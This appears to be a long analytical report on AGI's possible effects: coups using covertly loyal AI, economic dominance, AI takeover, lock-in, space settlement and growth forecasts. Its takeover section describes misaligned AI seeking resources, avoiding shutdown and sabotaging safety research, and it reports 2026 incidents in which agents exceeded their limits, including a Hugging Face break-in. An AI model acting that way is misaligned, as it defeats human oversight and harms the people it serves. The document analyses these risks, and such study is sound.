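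Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out resistance. In them, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides into catastrophe almost unopposed. He expects people to organise, split into camps and fight over AI, perhaps well before AGI exists, because people react to what they expect. For example, a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about to. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval set off by the expectation of advanced AI. Resistance would be most effective while employers still needed workers, because strikes achieve little once employers can do without the strikers.

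### AI-enabled coups

Some people might deliberately use AI to take power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could do this with systems that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. Most coups need cooperation from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as a summary of the paper notes.

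AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody inside an AI company could give its systems a loyalty that stayed hidden while armies and ministries around the world adopted them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and prepare a coup. Davidson and colleagues think that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

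They propose that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. Governments would buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's hidden instructions could control everything. The burden of these measures looks small compared with the risk, but the people best placed to enforce them, such as presidents and company executives, are also among the most likely plotters.

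A coup of this kind also needs AI that reliably obeys. OpenAI's trouble in 2026 with agents that exceeded their limits suggests that plotters could not yet count on such obedience. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that unreliable AI would make an attempted coup more dangerous, because the plotters would have to trust it with the means to seize power and would have few people left to keep it in check.

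### One country outgrowing the rest

Fast growth in automated industry could make one country far stronger than the others. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Binder stresses that this would apply equally to weapons, and that a country with few people but a large automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous one. He expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, so a two-year lead would give a smaller advantage early on.

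If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year for two years while everyone else grew by 3% a year, it would end up with about 56% of world output. If the other countries then started doubling every year too, its share would stay at that level. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains that countries growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. A lead widens only if growth keeps speeding up.

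Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one begins to grow rapidly two years before the other. In each, the first doubling of output takes a year, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Eight years after the leader starts, its output has doubled about 15 times and the other country's about 9 times. The leader's economy is then nearly a hundred times as large and produces about 99% of their combined output, though the leader has not attacked anyone or broken any international rule.

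For one country to outgrow the rest of the world, its growth would have to keep accelerating for years. In Binder's estimates, automated industry can grow only so fast with any given set of production methods, so acceleration would need a steady supply of better methods. Forethought considers the most convincing objection to be that countries that fall behind can copy the leader's technology instead of inventing their own. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that copying would get harder once AI did the research, because no human employees would be left to leak secrets or to spy. But the commenter also said that other countries could attack the leader or cut off its trade. Nuclear weapons would make the threat of attack serious even against a much larger economy. Forethought concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it tried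 hard to.

### Whether AI systems could take power

AI systems might also end up in control. Developers train an AI system and cannot simply write down its goals. If training left a capable system with slightly wrong goals, it would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down, since both help with almost any goal. Meanwhile, companies and armies would be handing decisions to AI because it makes them faster and more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise AI labour at that speed and scale. A system with the wrong goals might therefore gain control through the decisions people hand to it, without having to seize power.

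There are several reasons to doubt this. Rival developers would build many different systems, which might check one another. People could use trustworthy AI to examine other AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that systems good enough to do useful safety research would keep improving their successors, so slightly wrong goals might not last long. But it adds that bad systems could sabotage this work, and the errors would then persist. Different systems could also share a flaw if their developers trained them in similar ways.

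Current evidence does not settle the question. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can go well beyond what their developers allow, but not that they seek power for its own sake. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of computer scientists thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, while 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or more. Some researchers therefore expect things to go well but still see a substantial risk of catastrophe.

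### Abundance and what stays scarce

The same machines could also make people healthier and richer. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagined AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, preventing or curing most infectious diseases and most cancers and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also hoped for rapid growth in poor countries. Hassabis's golden era of discovery is similar. Binder estimates that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone in the world could live like a wealthy American, and that the main obstacles would be political.

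In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that people have solved every practical problem and asks what they would do all day. Paid work would go first, but much of leisure would lose its point too. People would not need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains. Bostrom thinks they could still have pleasure, friendship, beauty and games with goals they set for themselves. John Maynard Keynes similarly warned in 1930 that people without economic problems would be "deprived of their traditional purpose", as O'Neill and colleagues recall. Restrepo argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that hardly anyone would notice in his AGI economy.

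Some things, most clearly land, would remain scarce however much machines produced. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, the resource's owners always receive the same share of output, so if the resource is land, rent per hectare rises as fast as output. If output grew a hundredfold and a family's income grew tenfold, the family could buy ten times as much of most things but rent only a tenth as much land. Taller buildings and better transport would help, and Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of usable land, but the amount of beachfront in the middle of an existing city would stay fixed.

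Status is even scarcer, because only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth and a famous painting has only one original. People in richer societies may compete harder for such things because nearly everyone can already afford everything else. People would probably also still want other people to provide some services, such as babysitting, which Binder expects Baumol's cost disease to make expensive.

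O'Neill and colleagues question whether growth is the right goal. They argue that once people have met their basic needs, more income adds little to their wellbeing, and that a much larger economy would probably use far more materials even if AI made each factory more efficient. This is a reasonable objection to endless growth in rich countries, but it is much less persuasive for the billions of people who cannot yet meet those needs. A tenfold rise in output could matter more to them than anything else on the list, provided that some of it reached them.

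### Lock-in

A change in who holds power matters most if nobody can reverse it. Lock-in is when a set of values, rulers or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time. No government has achieved lock-in, partly because rulers die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos as his successor to preserve his regime. Franco died in November 1975, and in June 1977 Spain held free elections with the new king's support.

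A ruler with AGI could train an AI system on his own views and make it his successor. It would never grow old, and Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that such a system could keep its goals intact for millions of years or longer, because computers can correct errors in stored information. Suppose that each copy of its instructions had a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between checks, and that the system used a majority vote among the copies to correct errors. If the copies fail independently, the chance that most of them are damaged is about three in a million with three copies and about one in eight trillion with nine. Any flaw in the original instructions would remain in every copy.

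AI would also weaken the other forces that bring governments down. An automated army would not desert, an automated police force could find dissidents before they organised, and strikes would not hurt an economy that did not need workers. Foreign rivals could still bring a government down, which is why lock-in worries people most when one country or company has outgrown all the others.

Lock-in can happen without dictatorship, and it can preserve something good, such as a permanent ban on slavery. But if people in 1700 had made their moral views permanent, they would have kept slavery. People today probably also hold some views that their descendants will find just as wrong, and even a well-intentioned lock-in would preserve those views.

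Several things could prevent it. As long as several countries hold comparable power, none can impose its values everywhere, though each could still entrench its own regime at home. Written values also need interpretation in situations their writers never imagined. American judges have read new meanings into a constitution from 1787, and an AI system applying old instructions to a new world might also drift from their original meaning, unless it kept records detailed enough to work out what its makers would have said. Lawmakers could require that any AI system with public authority lose that authority after a fixed term unless voters renewed it. Such a rule would hold only if somebody outside the system could switch the system off.

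## Who would own and settle space

Most of the Solar System's energy and raw material has no owner. If machines could build copies of themselves in space, a country or company with a slight head start might end up with most of it. The main treaty on space dates from 1967, when diplomats were thinking about astronauts and nuclear weapons.

### Why an early start could matter

Suppose two companies send identical self-copying factories to the Moon, and both double at the same rate, but one lands first. The first company's industry stays 2^(L/T) times as large as the other's, where L is its lead and T is the doubling time. If each company keeps whatever it reaches, they will have divided the resources in that proportion when they run out. The table gives the first company's share.

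| Lead | Industry doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 years | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 years | 85% | 97% | 99.9% |

The second company could make up for its late start by sending more equipment, but the cost rises quickly with the delay. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury, solar collectors double about every seven months. At that rate, a rival that started four years late would need to launch more than 100 times as much equipment as the leader first did to draw level. If the leader had launched $1 billion worth, the rival would need over $100 billion worth.

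Rivals might also notice a swarm of collectors too late. At the same rate, one that was 1% complete would be finished in less than four years. Until then, rivals might mistake it for an asteroid mine with an unusually large power supply.

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to seizing land. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because Russia had better weapons than its neighbours, and modern Russia still benefits from that land. But people already lived on the land Russia took. In space, a leading country could come to dominate others without fighting them or making them poorer, so they would have less reason to intervene while they still could.

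### Launch dominance

At first, any space industry depends on rockets from Earth, and SpaceX is far ahead in launching them. Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026) introduces a November discussion in which Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, who used to research space governance at Forethought, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying.

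That figure is plausible if Starship succeeds. Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent* describes a scenario for about 2030 in which Starship flies at least 300 times a year with at least 100 tonnes each time. China's Long March 5 flies at most 20 times with 25 tonnes, and Europe's Ariane 6 flies 12 times with up to 22 tonnes. Starship would then lift at least 30,000 tonnes a year and the other two about 760 tonnes together, so Starship would carry about 98% of the total. This comparison leaves out China's other rockets, including any reusable ones it builds by then. Semafor's *How the US wins against China* reported in June 2026 that China had not yet developed a reusable rocket.

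Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether the United States could use its lead to keep rivals out of space. The most direct way would be to shoot down their rockets. Golden Dome, an American missile-defence programme, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles soon after launch. A rocket carrying mining machines climbs much like a missile, so the same interceptors could probably hit it.

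These weapons do not exist yet, as Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* points out. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half, so only a few would be near a given launch site at a time, and constant coverage would take a great many. The consulting firm AlixPartners reports cost estimates for Golden Dome from $185 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on what the system includes. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, attacking them with lasers from the ground, or striking American launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. This seems likely if the rival has nuclear weapons, since shooting down its rockets would be an act of war.

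A country could gain an advantage more quietly by occupying the best orbits. According to AlixPartners, China filed for 203,000 satellite slots in December 2025 under rules that give priority to whoever files first. But those rules require operators of large networks to launch their satellites by fixed deadlines or lose part of their claim.

Talk of a race may exaggerate how determined the competitors are. Casey Dreier, The Planetary Society's policy chief, says in *Is there really a space race between the US and China* (2026) that a race brings in money quickly but makes spending hard to sustain after somebody wins. The United States won the race to the Moon in 1969 and stopped sending people there after 1972. Dreier adds that NASA's budget does not match the priority politicians now claim to give to beating China.

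### Where the contest would be decided

One country or company could gain lasting control at three points: on Earth, by having the best AI and the largest industry; in the Solar System, by capturing much of the Sun's energy; or among the stars, by getting there first.

Growth on Earth might decide who owns space before space industry became significant. Holz's forecast implies a space industry with about 0.6 megawatts of power in 2030. Doubling every year, it would take 25 years to match the world's present energy use. At the same rate, industry on Earth would take only about six years to grow 64-fold and approach its heat limit. Whoever led at the end of those six years would probably have the best rockets too. A weaker country could still overtake the leader by concentrating on space, where industry could keep growing after industry on Earth reached its limit, but the stronger countries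 would have to leave it alone for a decade or two.

Control of the Sun's energy would matter more than a head start in launching probes. A probe launched today at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Proxima Centauri in about 42 years. A rival could spend 31 years building Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, then launch at half the speed of light and arrive about three years earlier, with enough power left to send many more probes. If heat slowed construction by a decade, the first probe would reach Proxima Centauri first, but the swarm's owner could still be first to most other stars.

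MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack. An attacker 100 light-years away sees a system's defences as they were a century ago, and its weapons take at least another century to arrive, so it has to prepare for 200 years of construction that it cannot observe. The defender can use all the energy of its star and see approaching fleets, though not weapons travelling at light speed. The first settler of a system could therefore keep it, but would struggle to take systems from others. This defensive advantage would take time to build up, because a probe that had just landed could not defend anything.

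### Closing orbit with debris

A country that already had industry beyond the Earth might try to shut others in by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the average number of fatal collisions per launch:

E = nσvT

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is its speed relative to the fragments and T is the time it spends among them. The rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket on its way to deep space crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes, so E is now about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which means losing about one rocket in two million.

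Satellites could also create debris by accident, through a chain reaction of collisions known as Kessler syndrome. Under one pessimistic estimate in the note, this would make the crossing 500,000 times as dangerous. E would then be 0.25, and 78% of launches would still succeed. Satellites would be at far greater risk because they stay in the debris for years.

Deliberate debris would be worse. If somebody released 10,000 tonnes of it (a hundred Starship loads) in grains one millimetre wide, each launch would suffer an average of 1.7 collisions by the note's formula, and fewer than one in five would get through. With 40,000 tonnes, about one in 900 would. These figures assume that every grain that hits a rocket destroys it, though shielding could stop many of them. Small grains also fall back to Earth fairly soon, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them, and rivals would see this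 happening.

In the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, the author says that debris turned out to be a much smaller problem for long-term strategy than it first seemed, and that there could be much better ways to block launches.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty entered into force in October 1967, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs. Article I gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II forbids countries to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". A country therefore cannot annex the Moon or gain title to part of it by settling there.

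The treaty does not specify whether somebody who digs up lunar ice owns it. Congress addressed this for US citizens in a 2015 act. The US Code's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* (2019) entitles an American who recovers space resources commercially to own, use and sell them, in line with the country's international obligations. Congress also stated that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water.

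One critic in The Space Review argues that Article II also binds companies, because Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. On that reading, Congress had no power to grant the right. Another critic there notes that the act defines a space resource as any non-living resource in place in outer space, which could include land. The act limits ownership to resources that somebody has "obtained", but it is unclear what obtaining land would mean.

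The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, support the American position. Dozens of countries have joined since, but China and Russia have not. The accords are not legally binding. Their signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and that they will respect "safety zones" around one another's operations, where visitors should coordinate with the operator. The zones are supposed to be temporary and to respect the right of free access.

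These rules leave a large gap for self-copying industry. A company could mine a tonne of lunar rock and, under American law, own it. If the company built a second mining machine from the rock, it would own that too, because Article VIII of the treaty protects ownership of objects built on a celestial body. The second machine would need its own safety zone. After 20 doublings, the company would have about a million machines without ever having claimed any land. The machines could use up an entire small asteroid. A court might decide that this was appropriation by "other means", but the treaty does not define how much use is too much. Sunlight raises a similar problem, because collectors close to the Sun would shade those farther out.

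Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice, and in that year a fast-growing industry could double once or more.

The gap already matters to private companies. In Fresh Air's *Inside the race between Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos for control* (2026), the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, who has profiled both men, explains how it arose. He says that even their severe critics think the American government was right to open space to business. But without rules, one or two people with enough money can take over the market.

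The Moon Agreement of 1979 called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but no country that launches its own astronauts has ratified it. The rules for mining the international seabed are more practical. A company that wants to explore proposes an area big enough for two mines of similar value, and the International Seabed Authority can reserve half for developing countries. A similar rule for asteroids would allow mining but limit what an early leader could take. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to reach an agreement well in advance, which would probably be easier while several of them still thought they might win.

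### Governing another star

A government on Earth would wait eight and a half years for a reply from a settlement at Proxima Centauri, and 200 years for one from a settlement 100 light-years away. Ships took several months to sail from Britain to Australia in the early 1800s, and by the 1850s Britain had given most of its Australian colonies their own elected governments.

Laws would also be hard to enforce. If settlers at Proxima broke one, the news would take 4.25 years to reach Earth, and ships travelling at half the speed of light would take another 8.5 years to reach Proxima. If the settlers' industry doubled every year, it would have grown nearly 7,000-fold by then, and they could probably defeat anything Earth had sent.

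The founders could instead send AI systems with fixed instructions to enforce the law locally. Those systems might keep the original laws in force for a very long time, but this would be lock-in rather than government from Earth. If voters on Earth changed a law, distant settlements would still be following the old version centuries later.

A government that cared more about control than efficiency might prefer to found no colonies, and instead send machines to bring resources home from other stars, so that no new society would arise to disobey it. This is unattractive because the return trip would take either a lot of energy or a lot of time. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules, and accelerating that kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴, not counting the energy needed to stop it. At 1% of the speed of light, the energy needed is less than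 1% of what fusion releases, but the trip from Proxima takes 425 years.

Laser light would carry energy home faster than any ship, but a beam from a mirror one kilometre wide would spread to about 100,000 kilometres on the way from Proxima. To catch the whole beam, the receiver would have to be about eight times as wide as the Earth. The owners would also have to trust the machines, because any machines able to build such equipment could also build an independent industry, and people on Earth would learn of it only years later.

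### People or machines

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, expects machines to settle space while people mostly stay on Earth. His view is supported by how hard it is to keep people alive on long journeys. People could still follow once machines had built them somewhere to live. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the first missions to other stars would carry information and machinery to start a new civilisation, with no living people on board.

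Musk seemed to go further in October 2026. According to Mother Jones, he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and is then no longer needed. In 2014 Musk had said he hoped humans would not be just a bootloader.

Mother Jones connects the remark with AI successionism, the belief that humans are a stepping stone to a worthier successor. It reads the post as welcoming AI that tramples humanity on its way to the stars. More mildly, the post could also mean that building such AI is one of humanity's achievements and that people go on living. Musk has also said for years that he wants people to live on Mars. His AI company did not immediately answer when Mother Jones asked whether successionism was its policy.

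Successionists often compare AI to children. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children", who would inherit the world as ordinary children do. But children do not usually push their parents aside, and most people alive today never agreed to be replaced. Even if the successors had better lives than ours, that would not obviously justify harming people who already exist.

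It is also unclear whether the successors would have any experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nobody knows what makes something conscious, and that companies have commercial reasons to make some AI systems seem to have feelings and others deny it. If the machines felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with extraordinary buildings that nobody would enjoy. If they did have feelings, they might deserve rights, including the right to own what they settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that giving each copy of an AI system one vote would hand most power to whichever system copied itself fastest. The same problem would arise if each copy could claim its own asteroid.

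### Whether to expand at all

The best-known argument for the importance of space settlement is Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Machines around each star could do 10⁴² calculations a second, and simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ a second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent roughly 10²⁹ possible lives. Even if only biological people counted, with 10 billion living around each star, every second of delay would prevent about 30 trillion.

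Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them 10 million years late would waste at most about 1% of the time available. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay at least that long.

Many philosophers reject the starting point, because someone who never exists loses nothing. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of this view, worries that people could use such enormous numbers to excuse almost any harm to those alive now.

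The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but questions the arithmetic. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would last about five centuries on average. If every century were worth the same, halving the risk in this century alone would add only half a century's worth of value. Settling the galaxy would make later centuries more valuable, but humanity would first have to survive long enough to do it. Bostrom's numbers matter only if the risk eventually falls to almost nothing and stays there.

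Supporters of expansion think it would reduce the risk, since a disaster on one planet would spare the others. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that it would probably raise the risk. He counts long-range nuclear missiles as a result of the space age, because they travel through space. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Separate settlements might arm against each other, and whoever controlled the space around the Earth might rule everyone on it. Deudney would keep satellites, scientific missions and arms control, but give up on colonies for the foreseeable future. Replacing human settlers with machines would do little to address his concerns, because most of these dangers depend on who controls the energy and weapons.

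The safety of settling more stars depends largely on whether a disaster could spread between them. If each settled star system had a one-in-a-million chance of starting such a disaster, a billion systems would start about a thousand, and settling more stars would make everyone less safe. If no disaster could spread that far, or if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, settling more stars would make it almost certain that some survive.

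The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith raise more immediate problems in *A City on Mars* (2023). Nobody knows whether people can safely have children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of the Earth's. Mars would be a poor refuge, because even an Earth damaged by nuclear war or climate change would be easier to live on. They also expect competition for the few best sites on the Moon to increase the danger of conflict between nuclear powers. They recommend decades of research, then large-scale settlement if it proves possible. Sending machines instead of people would avoid the medical problems but make the conflict over sites more urgent, because machines could arrive sooner and occupy the sites faster.

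## What economic history and forecasters say

Most arguments about AGI's effects, including those about bottleneck tasks and robots that build robots, rely on models of things that have not happened yet. Economic history and expert forecasts are a partial check on these arguments. Growth has jumped in the past by as much as anyone now expects from AGI, but there have also been about 150 years in which no invention noticeably changed the American growth rate.

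### Three eras of growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He found that three eras, each with its own growth rate, fit the data well. The table uses that paper's figures for foraging and farming, and the industrial doubling time from his later IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

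| Era | World output doubled about every | Growth a year | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 10 by 2008 |

Growth became roughly 250 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast with industry. A third jump of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. In his essay, Hanson estimates a doubling time of a week to a month, probably because his preferred curve had the economy doubling every 6.3 years in the industrial era. That curve implied world growth was heading towards about 12% a year, but the world economy took 19 years to double after 2000.

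Two earlier jumps are too few to predict a third. Using a different curve that fitted almost as well, Hanson estimated a next doubling time of 18 days to four years, starting between 1963 and 2162. His May 2000 draft gave the next doubling time in weeks, and his December version gave it in days.

His explanation of why AGI might cause a jump is more useful than his dates. Most inventions improve only a small part of the economy. Even very advanced nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing is less than a tenth of American GDP. Wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace workers in general would affect nearly the whole economy.

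Machines have replaced workers for centuries without such a jump. Hanson compares human tasks to land and machine ability to a rising sea. Usually the sea covers a little land at a time, and the tasks that remain become more valuable. But if many jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small rise would flood them all at once.

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be detailed copies of human brains, with the same strengths and weaknesses as people. His plateau is more plausible for such machines than for today's AI. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of ten mental abilities in which current models do well at reading and mathematics but poorly at long-term memory. These uneven abilities suggest that machines will take over jobs more gradually, unless the lack of a single ability, such as learning on the job, prevents them from doing the work of thousands of occupations.

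### Growth that speeds up with size

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains the acceleration without dividing history into eras. Discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, and more people have more ideas. For most of history, better technology let the world feed more people without making them much richer, and the extra people had further ideas. In his simplest model, the population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size.

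In Kremer's data, the growth rate of world population rose roughly in proportion to population for centuries. Between 1500 and 1960 the population rose about 7-fold, from 425 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose about 8-fold, from 0.25% to 2% a year. Growth would still accelerate if ideas got harder to find. If each invention added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, a population ten times as large would still grow between four and five times as fast.

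Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people developed faster. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa were far more densely populated than the Americas, which were more densely populated than Australia and Tasmania.

The pattern then broke. The population was nearly 50% larger in 1980 than in 1960, but it was growing slightly more slowly, and its growth rate has fallen much further since. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced many extra inventors. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that such limits might not apply if machines could replace human labour. A richer economy can build more computers, even if its people do not want more children. If those computers could do research, AGI would restore the link between extra output and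 extra inventors.

David Roodman studied output instead of population for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He gave a simple example of how growth accelerates when an economy reinvests in technology as well as in people and machines. Suppose these inputs and output all start at 1. If each input doubles in a generation, output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and machines and each produces twice as much. The larger output allows larger investments, so in the next generation each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36.

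Roodman fitted a model of this kind, with random shocks, to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes this as a sign that the model stops working at some point, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding.

Growth between 1820 and 1913 was faster than his model predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower. Older models of this type have done worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, partly as a joke, calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A similar curve that Hanson tried in 2000 reached infinite output in 2004.

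### Two per cent a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870, which doubles it every 35 years. The long-run rate hardly changed as factories switched to electric motors, offices bought computers and nearly everyone got the internet. Hanson found the same for the whole world between 1950 and 2003, when no single technology visibly affected total output.

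This is the best evidence against explosive growth, because the data are good and the inventions were important. But electricity and computers may still have made a difference by keeping growth from falling well below 2%, and AI might do the same.

The steady growth in the American record is weaker evidence about AGI, partly because the technologies behind it all left people with essential work to do. In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces this kind of steady growth. The record also begins after industrialisation had started, so it covers only one of Hanson's eras. An economist in 1700 with 150 years of good statistics would have had good reason to expect growth of a tenth of a percent a year to continue.

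In one of the fastest long booms, China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. A large society can therefore reorganise itself fast enough to sustain about a third of the growth rate that counts as explosive, with people still doing the work.

### How weak the oldest numbers are

Nobody recorded world output in the Stone Age, so the early figures are estimates. Hanson's come from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who estimated output from population and the living standards implied by population growth. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people, multiplied by $400 a year each, a standard guess at bare subsistence. For most of the record, the output figures are therefore essentially population figures.

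The population figures are rough too, and an error in one entry can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. Kremer's table has 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, so growth slowed from about 0.12% a year in the first thousand years to 0.04% in the second. If the true figure for AD 1 were half as large, growth would have doubled instead, from 0.05% to 0.11%.

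Hanson's foraging era has even less support. It depends mostly on two population estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million people about 750,000 years ago. In the forum discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a commenter who had built a model of long-run growth conceded that the data are so bad that complicated math may add little to ordinary argument.

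Growth has still accelerated overall, because a twofold error in the old data cannot explain the difference between 0.1% and 3% a year. But the old data cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly as the economy got larger or jumped between eras. This matters because the slow growth since 1990 is hard to reconcile with smooth acceleration but is expected in the middle of an era.

### When forecasters expect AGI

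Forecasters use "AGI" for quite different things, which explains part of the spread in their dates.

| Who and when | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May 2026 | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
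| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, April 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a long conversation in which judges try to expose it and assembling a model car with a robot | Median 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | An AI that a leading AI company would keep in preference to its human programmers | Around 2027 or 2028 in several of its methods |

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of experts. AI Impacts asked the same researchers when machines could perform every task and when they could fully automate every occupation. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do the second by 2116, almost 70 years later than their 50% date for the first. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks.

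The year 2050 in the second row is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agree that it exists. An 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with half of that falling before 2050, implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. The panel's superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

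In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that they now work about twice as fast as they would without AI. He expects the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, to double every five months, and thinks companies could do without human programmers when the speed-up reaches 20. The gain would then have grown from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or until about May 2028.

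The starting point is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up, but a METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because enthusiastic users were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that it may not.

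### How large the effects might be

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy to rate the size of AI's effects in 2040. The institute used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies, on which a credit card is a "technology of the decade", electricity a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium".

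In the 2025 round, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium, and 15% that it would be no more important than the video recorder. By spring 2026, they gave a 35% chance that it would be a technology of the century, 24% that it would be a technology of the millennium, and 11% that it would reach the level above, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans. The experts therefore considered an effect on the scale of agriculture or greater about as likely as one on the scale of electricity, while the public expected a smaller effect.

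Economists' growth forecasts were much lower. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups, which included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official long-run forecasts of about 1.7%.

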